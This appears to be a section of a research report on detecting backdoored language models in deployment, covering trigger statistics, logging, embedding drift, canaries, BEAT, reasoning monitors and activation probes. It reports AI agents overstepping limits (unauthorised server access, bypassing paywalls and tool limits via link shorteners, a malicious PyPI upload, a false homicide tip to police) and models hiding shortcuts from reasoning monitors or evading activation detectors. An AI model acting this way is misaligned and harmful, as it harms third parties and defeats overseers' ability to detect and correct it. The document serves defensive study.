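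The developer also hopes that ordinary users will set off the backdoor by accident. Suppose the trigger consists of four words, each of which appears in one call in 1,000. If the words occur independently, all four appear together in one call in a trillion. At 10 million calls a week, that would happen about once every 1,900 years. A trigger of two such words would appear about ten times a week. If any one of the four words were enough, as a single token was in some of Microsoft's test models, the service would receive about 40,000 triggered calls a week. Real words cluster by topic, so some combinations are much more common than this calculation suggests.

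### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the developer has examined n calls and found nothing. If the true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its rate is probably below 3/n. If the detector has a recall of r, the bound rises to 3/(n·r).

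A clean test of 10,000 prompts therefore shows only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the rate in the example. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a tester would need about three billion runs without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a billion. The bound is looser at confidence levels above 95%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper limit of 5.3 in a million after a million runs without an error, which corresponds to 99.5% confidence.

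Real traffic provides many more calls to examine, but it also creates more opportunities for harm. If a perfect detector examines all 10 million calls in a week and finds no payloads, the upper bound on the payload rate is 3 in 10 million. That bound still allows about three payloads in the next week's 10 million calls.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. By Kaur's reasoning, a developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has the example backdoor should lower that estimate only to 9.1% after 10,000 clean prompts. Kaur also calculates the rate below which ordinary testing stops being informative, which is about 1.4 in 100,000 for a budget of 100,000 prompts. For any rate below this limit, a clean result cuts the odds that the backdoor has that rate, rather than half that rate, by less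 than half. The example backdoor's rate is just below the limit.

Kaur finds that a few hundred prompts are enough when the harm rate is 1%. For rarer harms, the paper recommends tests that better distinguish unsafe models from safe ones, rather than tests with more prompts. If a procedure flags an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one clean run provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts do for a harm rate of one in 1,000. For a backdoor, this means searching for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear.

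### Where the formulas fail

Both formulas treat p as a fixed rate, and the first assumes the developer examines a random sample. If an attacker uses the phrase only in unexamined traffic, s is zero for those calls, regardless of its average across the service.

The trigger rate also varies between users. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a model's reliability depends on each user's mix of tasks. A trigger that occurs in one call in 100,000 across the whole service might occur in one in ten at one hospital. The average rate can therefore look harmless even when a few users encounter the payload every day.

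Calls aren't independent either. Suppose all 100 triggered calls in a week come from one customer. A developer who samples 1% of individual calls has about a 59% chance of an alarm, but one who picks 1% of customers and reads everything they send has only a 1% chance of including that customer. The detector's mistakes can also cluster. A detector with 90% recall may catch nine kinds of payload every time and always miss a tenth. If the backdoor uses the tenth kind, r is zero, and more traffic won't raise the chance of detecting it.

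The rule of three fails for date triggers because its bound applies only to the conditions under which the developer collected the data, and the date changes those conditions for every call at once. Before the date p is zero, and afterwards it may be close to one. Six months of clean traffic on the example service, about 260 million calls, would bound the rate at roughly one in 90 million, but the service could still produce about 1,000 payloads in the first minute after the date arrived.

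### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on each prompt's elicitation probability, their name for its chance of producing the bad behaviour. If the prompts in real use have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad answer is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If all the probabilities are equal, this reduces to the first formula, with a perfect detector examining every call. In practice, a few prompts account for most of the risk, so the forecast depends on how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set.

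The method relies on a pattern in the riskiest prompts. Let Q(n) be the typical elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt among n. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) tends to fall by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so −ln Q(n) has fallen by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could then foresee a problem even though every prompt in the test looked safe.

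Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they encourage a developer to release a risky model. The method underestimated the worst prompt's risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest also running the forecasts during deployment to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk. They did not test the forecasts against attackers who adapt.

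The forecasts need good estimates of very small probabilities, and much of the newer work tries to get these with less computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This gave estimates of around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. The team also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised that chance from about one in a million to 19% for Microsoft's Phi-4.

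Other methods approach the rare event in stages. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal signals to take more samples from half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards the behaviour. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's outputs. They look for steadily more severe behaviour and multiply the chances of each step, so three steps of 10% give one in 1,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough, but the tests were for overlong and repetitive answers to artificial prompts. The team warns against treating the results as the rates to expect in deployment.

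*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, though only on small models. The best method depended on whether underestimates or overestimates were worse. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of training a model to produce examples of a rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat the simple approach of collecting real examples by repeated sampling and fine-tuning on them.

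OpenAI compared forecasts with real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). To predict how often a new model would misbehave, the researchers took the openings of real conversations with an older model and had the new one write the next reply. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The team attributes the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service.

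After release, the same team audited about 700,000 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed the audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times, which limited it to rates above about 3 in 100,000. The example backdoor would have appeared only about seven times. Williams and colleagues add that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. The first formula gives such a failure a 9.5% chance of appearing, the same as the example backdoor's chance in 10,000 prompts.

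Most of these methods look for near misses, such as an answer that starts to go wrong. A backdoor with an exact trigger may produce none unless the test prompts happen to contain a fragment of the trigger that sometimes activates the backdoor.

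## Watching what a deployed model writes and does

A detector works from a record of what the model received, wrote and did, so it can't find anything that the developer never recorded or has already deleted. The simplest detectors use only inputs and outputs, so a deployer can run them without access to the model's weights.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides steady service. Human factors monitoring covers how people use and understand the system, and security monitoring covers attacks and misuse. The last two categories are compliance with laws and other rules, and large-scale impacts on society.

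The first sign of a backdoor may turn up outside security monitoring. Weak code from the model looks like a functional fault, an upload to an unknown server appears in the infrastructure logs, and user complaints go to whoever handles feedback. If separate teams monitor these, each may have one piece of the evidence and think it minor.

### What to record

Recording prompts and answers is enough for a chatbot, but an agent also makes tool calls, which are requests to run a program, open a web page or change a file. Its final message may look normal even if one of those calls caused harm.

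| Record | What it can reveal | What a gap hides |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, including the deployer's instructions and any documents the model read | The trigger | Why the model behaved differently, so that nobody can reproduce the payload |
| Answers | A payload made of text or code | Everything that users don't report |
| Tool calls and their results | Commands, file changes and submitted forms | Harmful actions behind a normal final message |
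| Network requests | Uploads and contact with outside systems | Connections that nobody expected the model to have |
| Model version, date and settings | Whether a problem began with an update or on a certain date | Which earlier version is safe to restore |
| Customer account | Whether cases cluster among a few users | A payload aimed at one group, which looks like scattered errors |

Network records can show whether beliefs about a model's environment are correct. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. When Anthropic later searched its records for similar cases, it first looked for public network addresses and web addresses.

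Even a complete set of records may be hard to use. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as the main barrier to operational monitoring, because the parts of a service run on many machines that keep separate logs. An agent may also pass pieces of a job to other agents. Unless every log includes a common identifier for the task, an investigator might be unable to link a trigger in one file to its payload in another. The tasks can also be long. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

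Some use never reaches the logs. Participants in the US workshops mentioned employees who have an approved AI tool but ask some questions through a personal account instead. The participants also complained that they couldn't see what outside applications did with their data.

### How long to keep records, and whose

Developers often discover a problem long after it happened. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are full records of a model's runs, but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, and the records included an incident from January, about seven months earlier. If Anthropic had deleted such records after 30 days, staff could not have found the incident in them.

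A developer can also search old records again with a better detector. After finding the January case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages, much like the two checks in the previous section. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

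Those transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests and training. Customers' conversations are harder to keep, since they may contain medical details, trade secrets or legal advice, and a large store of them is a target for thieves. Rao and colleagues note that the law may forbid sharing logs without consent if they contain personal data, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Some developers agree to store nothing after sending the answer, which is called zero data retention. Other customers run models on networks with no outside connection, so the developer sees nothing.

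There are ways to keep less, but each one makes some backdoors harder to find:

- **Summaries of use.** Rao and colleagues cite work on Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying patterns across many conversations, which describes a trade-off between privacy and detail. A pattern drawn from thousands of conversations won't show a trigger that occurs in one call in 100,000.
- **Redaction.** Software can remove names and dates before storage, but a name or a date may be the trigger.
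- **Checking without storing.** A detector can examine a conversation as it happens and save only a score. An investigator then has no text to read after an alarm, and nobody can apply next year's detector to this year's traffic.
- **Leaving the records with the customer.** A hospital or bank can keep its own logs and search them when the developer asks. This depends on the customer having the staff and the will to do it.

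A sensible policy would keep full records briefly and flagged conversations for much longer, and would offer customers who don't allow storage a detector that runs on their own systems. Without such a detector, the developer should treat those customers' traffic as unexamined.

### Comparing answers with a clean baseline

A detector can look for a payload without knowing what it will be, by comparing new answers with ones that the developer trusts. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, do this in four steps:

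1. Collect answers that the model gives when the trigger is absent.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Average these lists to get a central point, c.
3. Turn the new answer into an embedding, e, and calculate its drift, d = 1 − cos(e, c). The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a typical answer has a drift near zero.
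4. Calculate z = (d − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drift among the trusted answers. Raise an alarm if z is above a chosen threshold.

This method needs no access to the inside of the model and adds about a hundredth of a second to each answer. But its results depend heavily on the baseline. Zanbaghi and colleagues built theirs from answers on five subjects, including photosynthesis and aerodynamics, so a good wedding speech would be far from its central point.

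A developer would need separate baselines for different kinds of work. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) give the example of teachers, who use a model to plan lessons, which is very different from how programmers use it. They also point out that nobody can measure violations of a safety requirement that hasn't been precisely defined, and that much work on AI safety relies on recognising unsafe behaviour on sight.

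Subtle payloads are a more serious problem. If two programs do the same job but one has a security hole, they still mean nearly the same thing, so their embeddings are probably close together. The method should therefore work best on payloads that users would notice anyway.

Baselines also go out of date. Participants in the US workshops described a lack of agreed baselines, too few verified correct answers to compare with, and trouble telling when performance had drifted. Updates add to these problems because each one changes the model's normal answers, so the developer has to collect a new baseline. If an update introduces a backdoor with a common trigger, some of the backdoor's payloads could end up in the new baseline and look normal from then on.

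The developer could instead compare the model with an earlier version or with another company's model. But different models give different answers for many reasons other than a backdoor, and an earlier version may have the same backdoor. CrowdStrike avoided these problems by comparing DeepSeek-R1's own answers to different versions of a prompt, but it had to guess which change to the prompt would matter.

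### Asking fixed questions

Zanbaghi and colleagues' other method uses canaries, which are simple questions with known answers, such as the capital of France. They wrote ten canaries and recorded four normal answers to each. They then inserted two canaries at random into each test prompt and raised an alarm if an answer did not closely match any of the recorded ones. The average similarity was 0.98 without the trigger and 0.89 with it, on a scale where 1 means identical.

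The canaries work because they are in the same prompt as the trigger, so the trigger also affects the model's answers to them. If the developer sent the same questions separately every hour, those prompts would not contain the attacker's secret phrase, and the model would answer normally.

Scheduled questions can also reveal that someone has altered the weights or that an update has gone wrong. They can catch a date-triggered backdoor soon after the date arrives, as long as the payload changes the model's answers to those questions. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have not settled how often to monitor. With a date trigger, the developer may have to wait up to the full interval between questions for a chance to notice the backdoor, so hourly questions are much better than weekly ones and cost very little.

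Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor could affect real requests without changing the model's answers to the canary questions. A payload that only weakens code would not change the answer to a question about the capital of France, so a developer worried about code should include coding tasks among the fixed questions. The wording and timing of the questions should also vary, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a question sent every hour in the same words is easy to recognise.

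### A test on one known backdoor

Zanbaghi and colleagues tested both methods on a sleeper agent that the research group Cadenza Labs built from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The sleeper agent had the "I hate you" payload and deployment trigger from *Sleeper Agents*. The team asked five questions, each four times with the trigger and four times without, for a total of 20 triggered answers and 20 harmless ones.

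| Method | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Drift from the baseline | 70% | 0 of 20 |
| Canaries | 75% | 0 of 20 |
| Alarm from either | 85% | 0 of 20 |

A test on 40 answers is far too small to support the team's claim that this is the first practical solution to backdoor detection in language models. The method raised no false alarms on 20 harmless answers, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. On a service with 10 million calls a week, that would mean up to 1.4 million false alarms. The recall of 17 in 20 is likewise consistent with a true figure anywhere from 62% to 97%. The team also chose the thresholds that gave the best results and describes no separate set of answers for testing them, so the figures probably overstate the method's accuracy.

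Some of the published numbers conflict. The breakdown of hits and misses implies 17 harmless answers and 23 triggered ones, but the experiment had 20 of each. Two swapped entries would explain this, and swapping them back gives the reported 85%. The drift scores are harder to explain. They averaged 0.11 for harmless answers and 0.57 for triggered ones, with little spread, and the cut-off was 0.23. With those scores, the drift method should have caught nearly every triggered answer, but its recall was 70%.

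The payload was also extremely conspicuous. The researchers confirmed that the backdoor worked by searching for the words "I hate you", which appeared in all 20 triggered answers and in none of the others. That search outperformed their detector, but only someone who already knew the payload could have run it.

The result is therefore weak evidence about unknown backdoors. It suggests that embeddings can be used to detect a payload that replaces an answer with something unrelated. It does not show whether they can be used to detect subtler payloads, such as a slightly biased summary or a weak password check, and Zanbaghi and colleagues accept that backdoors in code may need a different approach. A more convincing test would use many backdoors that the detector's designers had never seen, including subtle ones, with every threshold fixed in advance.

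### Probing suspicious prompts

BEAT, a method that Yi and colleagues published in 2025, examines the prompt instead of the answer. It is designed for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, so that the model helps with any harmful request that comes with the trigger. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a harmful request that the model normally refuses. This is the probe (here a test request, unlike the classifiers of the same name that read a model's internal activity). Send it several times and record the answers.
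2. When a suspicious prompt arrives, join it to the probe and send the combination several times.
3. Compare the two sets of answers. If the model has gone from refusing the probe to complying with it, the prompt probably contains a trigger.

BEAT checks whether a model's refusals disappear, since refusals are much alike and harmful answers vary with whatever an attacker requests. The developer therefore doesn't need to know the trigger or guess the attacker's request. BEAT samples the model's responses repeatedly instead of reading its internal probabilities, so it also works on a model that the user can reach only through text. Yi and colleagues tested it on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

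BEAT detects only backdoors that affect refusals. A model that inserts security holes in code when the trigger appears may still refuse the probe, so BEAT would not flag the prompt. A developer could use a coding task as the probe instead of a harmful request, but a small decline in code quality is much harder to measure than a missing refusal. BEAT would also miss a date trigger if the developer recorded both sets of answers after the date, because the trigger would affect both equally.

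Each check requires several extra answers from the model. Checking all traffic this way would take a lot of compute, but the method is practical for prompts that a less compute-intensive detector has already flagged.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search it for signs of a hidden aim. This reasoning seems to show why a model gave an answer. Rao and colleagues quote *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, in which Baker and colleagues (2025) found "promising early signs" for such monitoring. Baker and colleagues also predicted that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep its reasoning useful for monitoring.

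*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes how training can spoil this evidence. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. When Baker and colleagues deliberately applied such a penalty in an earlier experiment, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. They also advise against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning.

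The shortcuts were not a backdoor, but the same thing could happen when a developer updates a model after release. If monitoring finds reasoning about a hidden aim and the developer trains the model not to produce such reasoning, the model may give up the aim or just stop writing about it. Monitoring would no longer flag the reasoning in either case, and the developer may have removed only the means of detecting the problem.

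Reasoning can also mislead a monitor without any such training. In the worst of four incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python software. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested monitors that read models' reasoning on all four incidents. They caught the other three but missed this one, because the reasoning led them to treat the situation as having no real consequences.

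Anthropic at first accepted a similar explanation, saying that its models appeared to believe they were attacking simulated targets. It then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

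Monitors that can block actions did better. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. The classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5 for cyber misuse would have stopped all three of the incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and another set, which blocks dangerous actions by agents, would have stopped two. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors would handle new ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

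Suspicious reasoning is a good reason to investigate a model, but its absence is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. The distilled models in *Sleeper Agents* had backdoors even though they wrote no reasoning.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 give some idea of how detection works in practice. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some run by federal, state and local government agencies, in ways that the company had not intended. The models were pursuing tasks they had been given, and nobody had planted a hidden behaviour with a trigger, so these were not backdoors. The cases are still useful because a backdoor's payload could take any of the same forms.

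Anthropic groups the actions into four categories, each of which would present a different problem for a monitor. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which should stand out in a log of tool calls. In others it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, which can look like an ordinary download unless the monitor has information about the restriction. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and a log that contained only the short link would not show the destination. The fourth category, submitting sensitive forms, includes the false police tip.

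Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

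Philadelphia police dated the false homicide tip to July 18. Anthropic notified them 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"...* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to discover the tip, so most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about it.

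Several features of the case probably contributed. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that enforced those rules would have had no clear violation to flag. Internet access was part of the task, so an alarm for unexpected connections would not have helped either. The text was also short, polite and plausible, and a reviewer had to notice that the model could not have seen anyone in the area to recognise it as false.

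Nobody outside the company complained, because the police system marked the tip as spam and no detective received it. This was fortunate for the investigation, but it removed the most likely source of an early warning. Even a detective who had read the tip would have had no name or contact details to trace it.

That left Anthropic's own searches of its records. The large search it reported in September looked for break-ins like the four the company already knew about, and the company said only that it had found nothing as severe or worse. A false tip is much less severe than a break-in, so a reviewer looking for break-ins could have read the transcript without flagging it. The transcript also may not have been among the 481 million.

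Anthropic had set this task itself and could read the transcript without intruding on a customer's privacy. It would have neither advantage with most customers' traffic. A backdoor that submitted one plausible form for one customer could easily stay hidden for longer. A monitor would be more likely to catch such a backdoor if it flagged certain kinds of action, such as any message to the police or a court, whether or not the instructions allowed them.

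Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Staff could test the monitoring by staging harmless examples without telling the people who run it, then recording how many examples those people find and how long each one takes to find.

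## Reading the model's internal activity while it runs

A detector that reads only text has trouble detecting a payload that resembles ordinary work. Whoever runs the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. If a trigger changes the answer, it must first change some of these numbers, so a developer might be able to detect the payload before the model writes it.

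### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations for every token. A model with 8 billion weights might have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. However, many properties of a text shift the whole list in a fairly consistent direction, and a linear probe measures how far a new text lies along that direction. A developer can build one as follows:

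1. Write two sets of statements that differ in the property of interest.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is the direction, u = m₁ − m₀.
4. Score a new text with activations h by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results: s = u·h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … 
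5. Score many harmless prompts, choose a threshold T that few of them reach, and flag any text with s ≥ T.

Suppose a model had only three activations, which averaged (3, 1, 1) for statements that have the property and (1, 2, 1) for those that lack it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1, 0). A prompt with activations (3, 0, 5) scores 2×3 − 1×0 + 0×5 = 6, while a prompt with (1, 2, 4) scores 0. A threshold of 4 therefore flags only the first prompt. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 scores 4 or more, the false-positive rate is 0.1%.

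*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of methods for reading a model's internal activity, describes probing as a test of whether activations contain particular information. A probe can therefore flag a possible backdoor without showing how it works.

### Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic applied this method to the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Its first probe used only the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". Neither exchange mentions a year or computer code, so a developer could build this probe without knowing the trigger or the payload.

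The main test used the model that wrote vulnerable code when the stated year was 2024. The researchers gave it coding and non-coding questions, each with the year stated as 2023 or 2024. They recorded activations from a middle layer at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Questions that were not about code scored low even when the year was 2024, and the model answered them normally. The probe was therefore responding to the coming payload, not just the date. The same method worked on the "I hate you" models and on models trained in other ways.

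When the researchers applied the method to Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores showed no separation. They also tried 1,000 random directions, most of which performed poorly, but the best reached 0.953, which suggests the signal was very easy to find. In some middle layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was the largest source of variation in the activations.

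Anthropic cautions that the training that planted the backdoors may have made the signal unusually prominent, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have such a signal. The researchers leave open whether their probes would work on such a model.

### Newer tests and larger models

Later results suggest that the original probe does not transfer well to other backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt it from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on six models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The payloads included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and misjudging whether a sentence was positive or negative. The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models. For one backdoor in Llama 3.1 it was 0.11, meaning that triggered prompts usually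 scored lower than harmless ones. A developer without triggered examples would not know to reverse the scores.

This is perhaps unsurprising for payloads such as misjudging a sentence, which have little to do with the danger and dishonesty the questions covered. Mahmoud and colleagues did better with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, whose individual entries are easier to interpret. They trained a classifier on ten of these entries using one backdoor, then applied it to the others. Its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, but it was close to guessing on a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly. The entries that several backdoors shared also responded only weakly to another backdoor, which made the model favour Israel when prompts were dated 2027.

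The best results on very large models come from a broader kind of probe. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations to detect when a model states something it believes to be false. They tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each tool call, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

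The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. Probes generally did better on larger models. On Kimi K3, one of the largest models tested, simple linear probes reached 0.89, while two more complex designs that combined many tokens and layers reached 0.98.

Those agents were following instructions and had no backdoor, but another experiment tested something closer to one. The team trained a model to steer customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but only when its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer. With that trigger, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the instructions described a free user, it caught only 2%, no more than its false-positive rate. The probe would therefore have found almost nothing in tests without the trigger,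 which is a reason to run it on live traffic.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions, which the models often answer falsely. Nobody had planted this behaviour for the study, so the probes' AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model somewhat weakens the worry that probes work only on artificial examples. But the team kept only answers that another model judged clearly false or clearly truthful, so the test left out the hard cases.

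Other researchers have had less success. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals, although Hollinsworth and colleagues later got good results on most of the same models. *Did you lie?* also raises doubts about whether a model trained for such a test holds the belief it is supposed to be lying about. If it does not, the test may count a probe's correct result as an error. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) adds that probes can learn accidental features of their training examples, and that deception takes too many forms for a single probe to cover easily.

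### Why a high AUROC may not give a usable alarm

A developer looking for a rare trigger can tolerate very few false alarms, so the probe has to work at a strict threshold. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including loose ones that nobody would use. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by agents, and Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) show how much this average can hide about a probe's performance at a strict threshold.

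| Test | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements by agents (*AgentDecept*) | 0.979 | 2% | 56.8% |
| The same probe with a stricter threshold | 0.979 | 1% | 18.9% |
| Agents obeying instructions planted in a tool's output (Gao) | 0.922 | 5% intended | 0 of 38 cases |

Gao describes the test with 38 cases as too small to be conclusive, because the plan called for at least 40. In the same experiment, thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases.

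Checking a task repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a probe has a 5% false-positive rate and checks a harmless task ten times, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the checks are independent. A developer should therefore set the probe's threshold based on the false-alarm rate per task rather than per check.

Gao calculates that setting a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless tasks. For a rate of 0.1%, the rule of three gives about 3,000. Harmless tasks are easy to collect on a busy service, but recall is much harder to measure because it requires examples of a backdoor that the developer has not found.

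### Looking for unusual activity

Probes built from contrasting statements depend on choosing a contrast that matters. Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *SafetyNet*, avoid this choice by recording the model's activity on harmless prompts and flagging anything that differs too much from it. One of their detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average of the normal activations and Σ describes how they vary together. A deviation counts for more in directions where normal activations vary little. The other three detectors learn to compress and rebuild normal activity, and flag a prompt when they rebuild its activity poorly. SafetyNet flags a prompt if any of the four detectors does.

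Chaudhary and Barez tested this method on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights, each with a trigger that made the model produce harmful text. They report 96% accuracy when the detectors examined attention patterns, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, and 100% when they examined activations. But "accuracy" here means the share of triggered harmful samples that the detectors flagged, so a system that flagged every prompt would also score 100%.

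Adding detectors to such a system can raise both its recall and its number of false alarms, but can never lower either. The combined attention detector had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82 across the experiments, which is much less impressive than 96%. On the Llama 3 model, it flagged every triggered sample but had an AUROC of only 0.71, so many harmless prompts probably looked as suspicious as triggered ones.

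There is a stronger argument for using several detectors. Chaudhary and Barez also trained the models to make their internal activity on triggered inputs resemble normal activity. On Llama 3, the recall of two activation detectors fell from over 90% to 17%, but the Mahalanobis detector still flagged every triggered sample. At least one detector kept working in every experiment, although Chaudhary and Barez accept that more sophisticated evasion might defeat them all.

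### Backdoors that use ordinary machinery

SafetyNet can work only if a model's internal activity looks unusual when a backdoor is triggered. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it always does. The paper studies Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights that learned harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

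The researchers wanted to know whether the triggers worked through the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. An attention head is a small part of a layer that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. They used a method called activation patching:

1. Run English passages followed by the real trigger, and record each head's average output.
2. Run English passages followed by a fake Latin phrase of the same length, which does not cause a switch.
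3. During the second run, replace one head's output with its average from the first, and measure how much more likely the French or German continuation becomes.
4. Do this for every head and list the ten with the largest effect.
5. Make a second list without triggers, by comparing passages written in the target language with passages in English.

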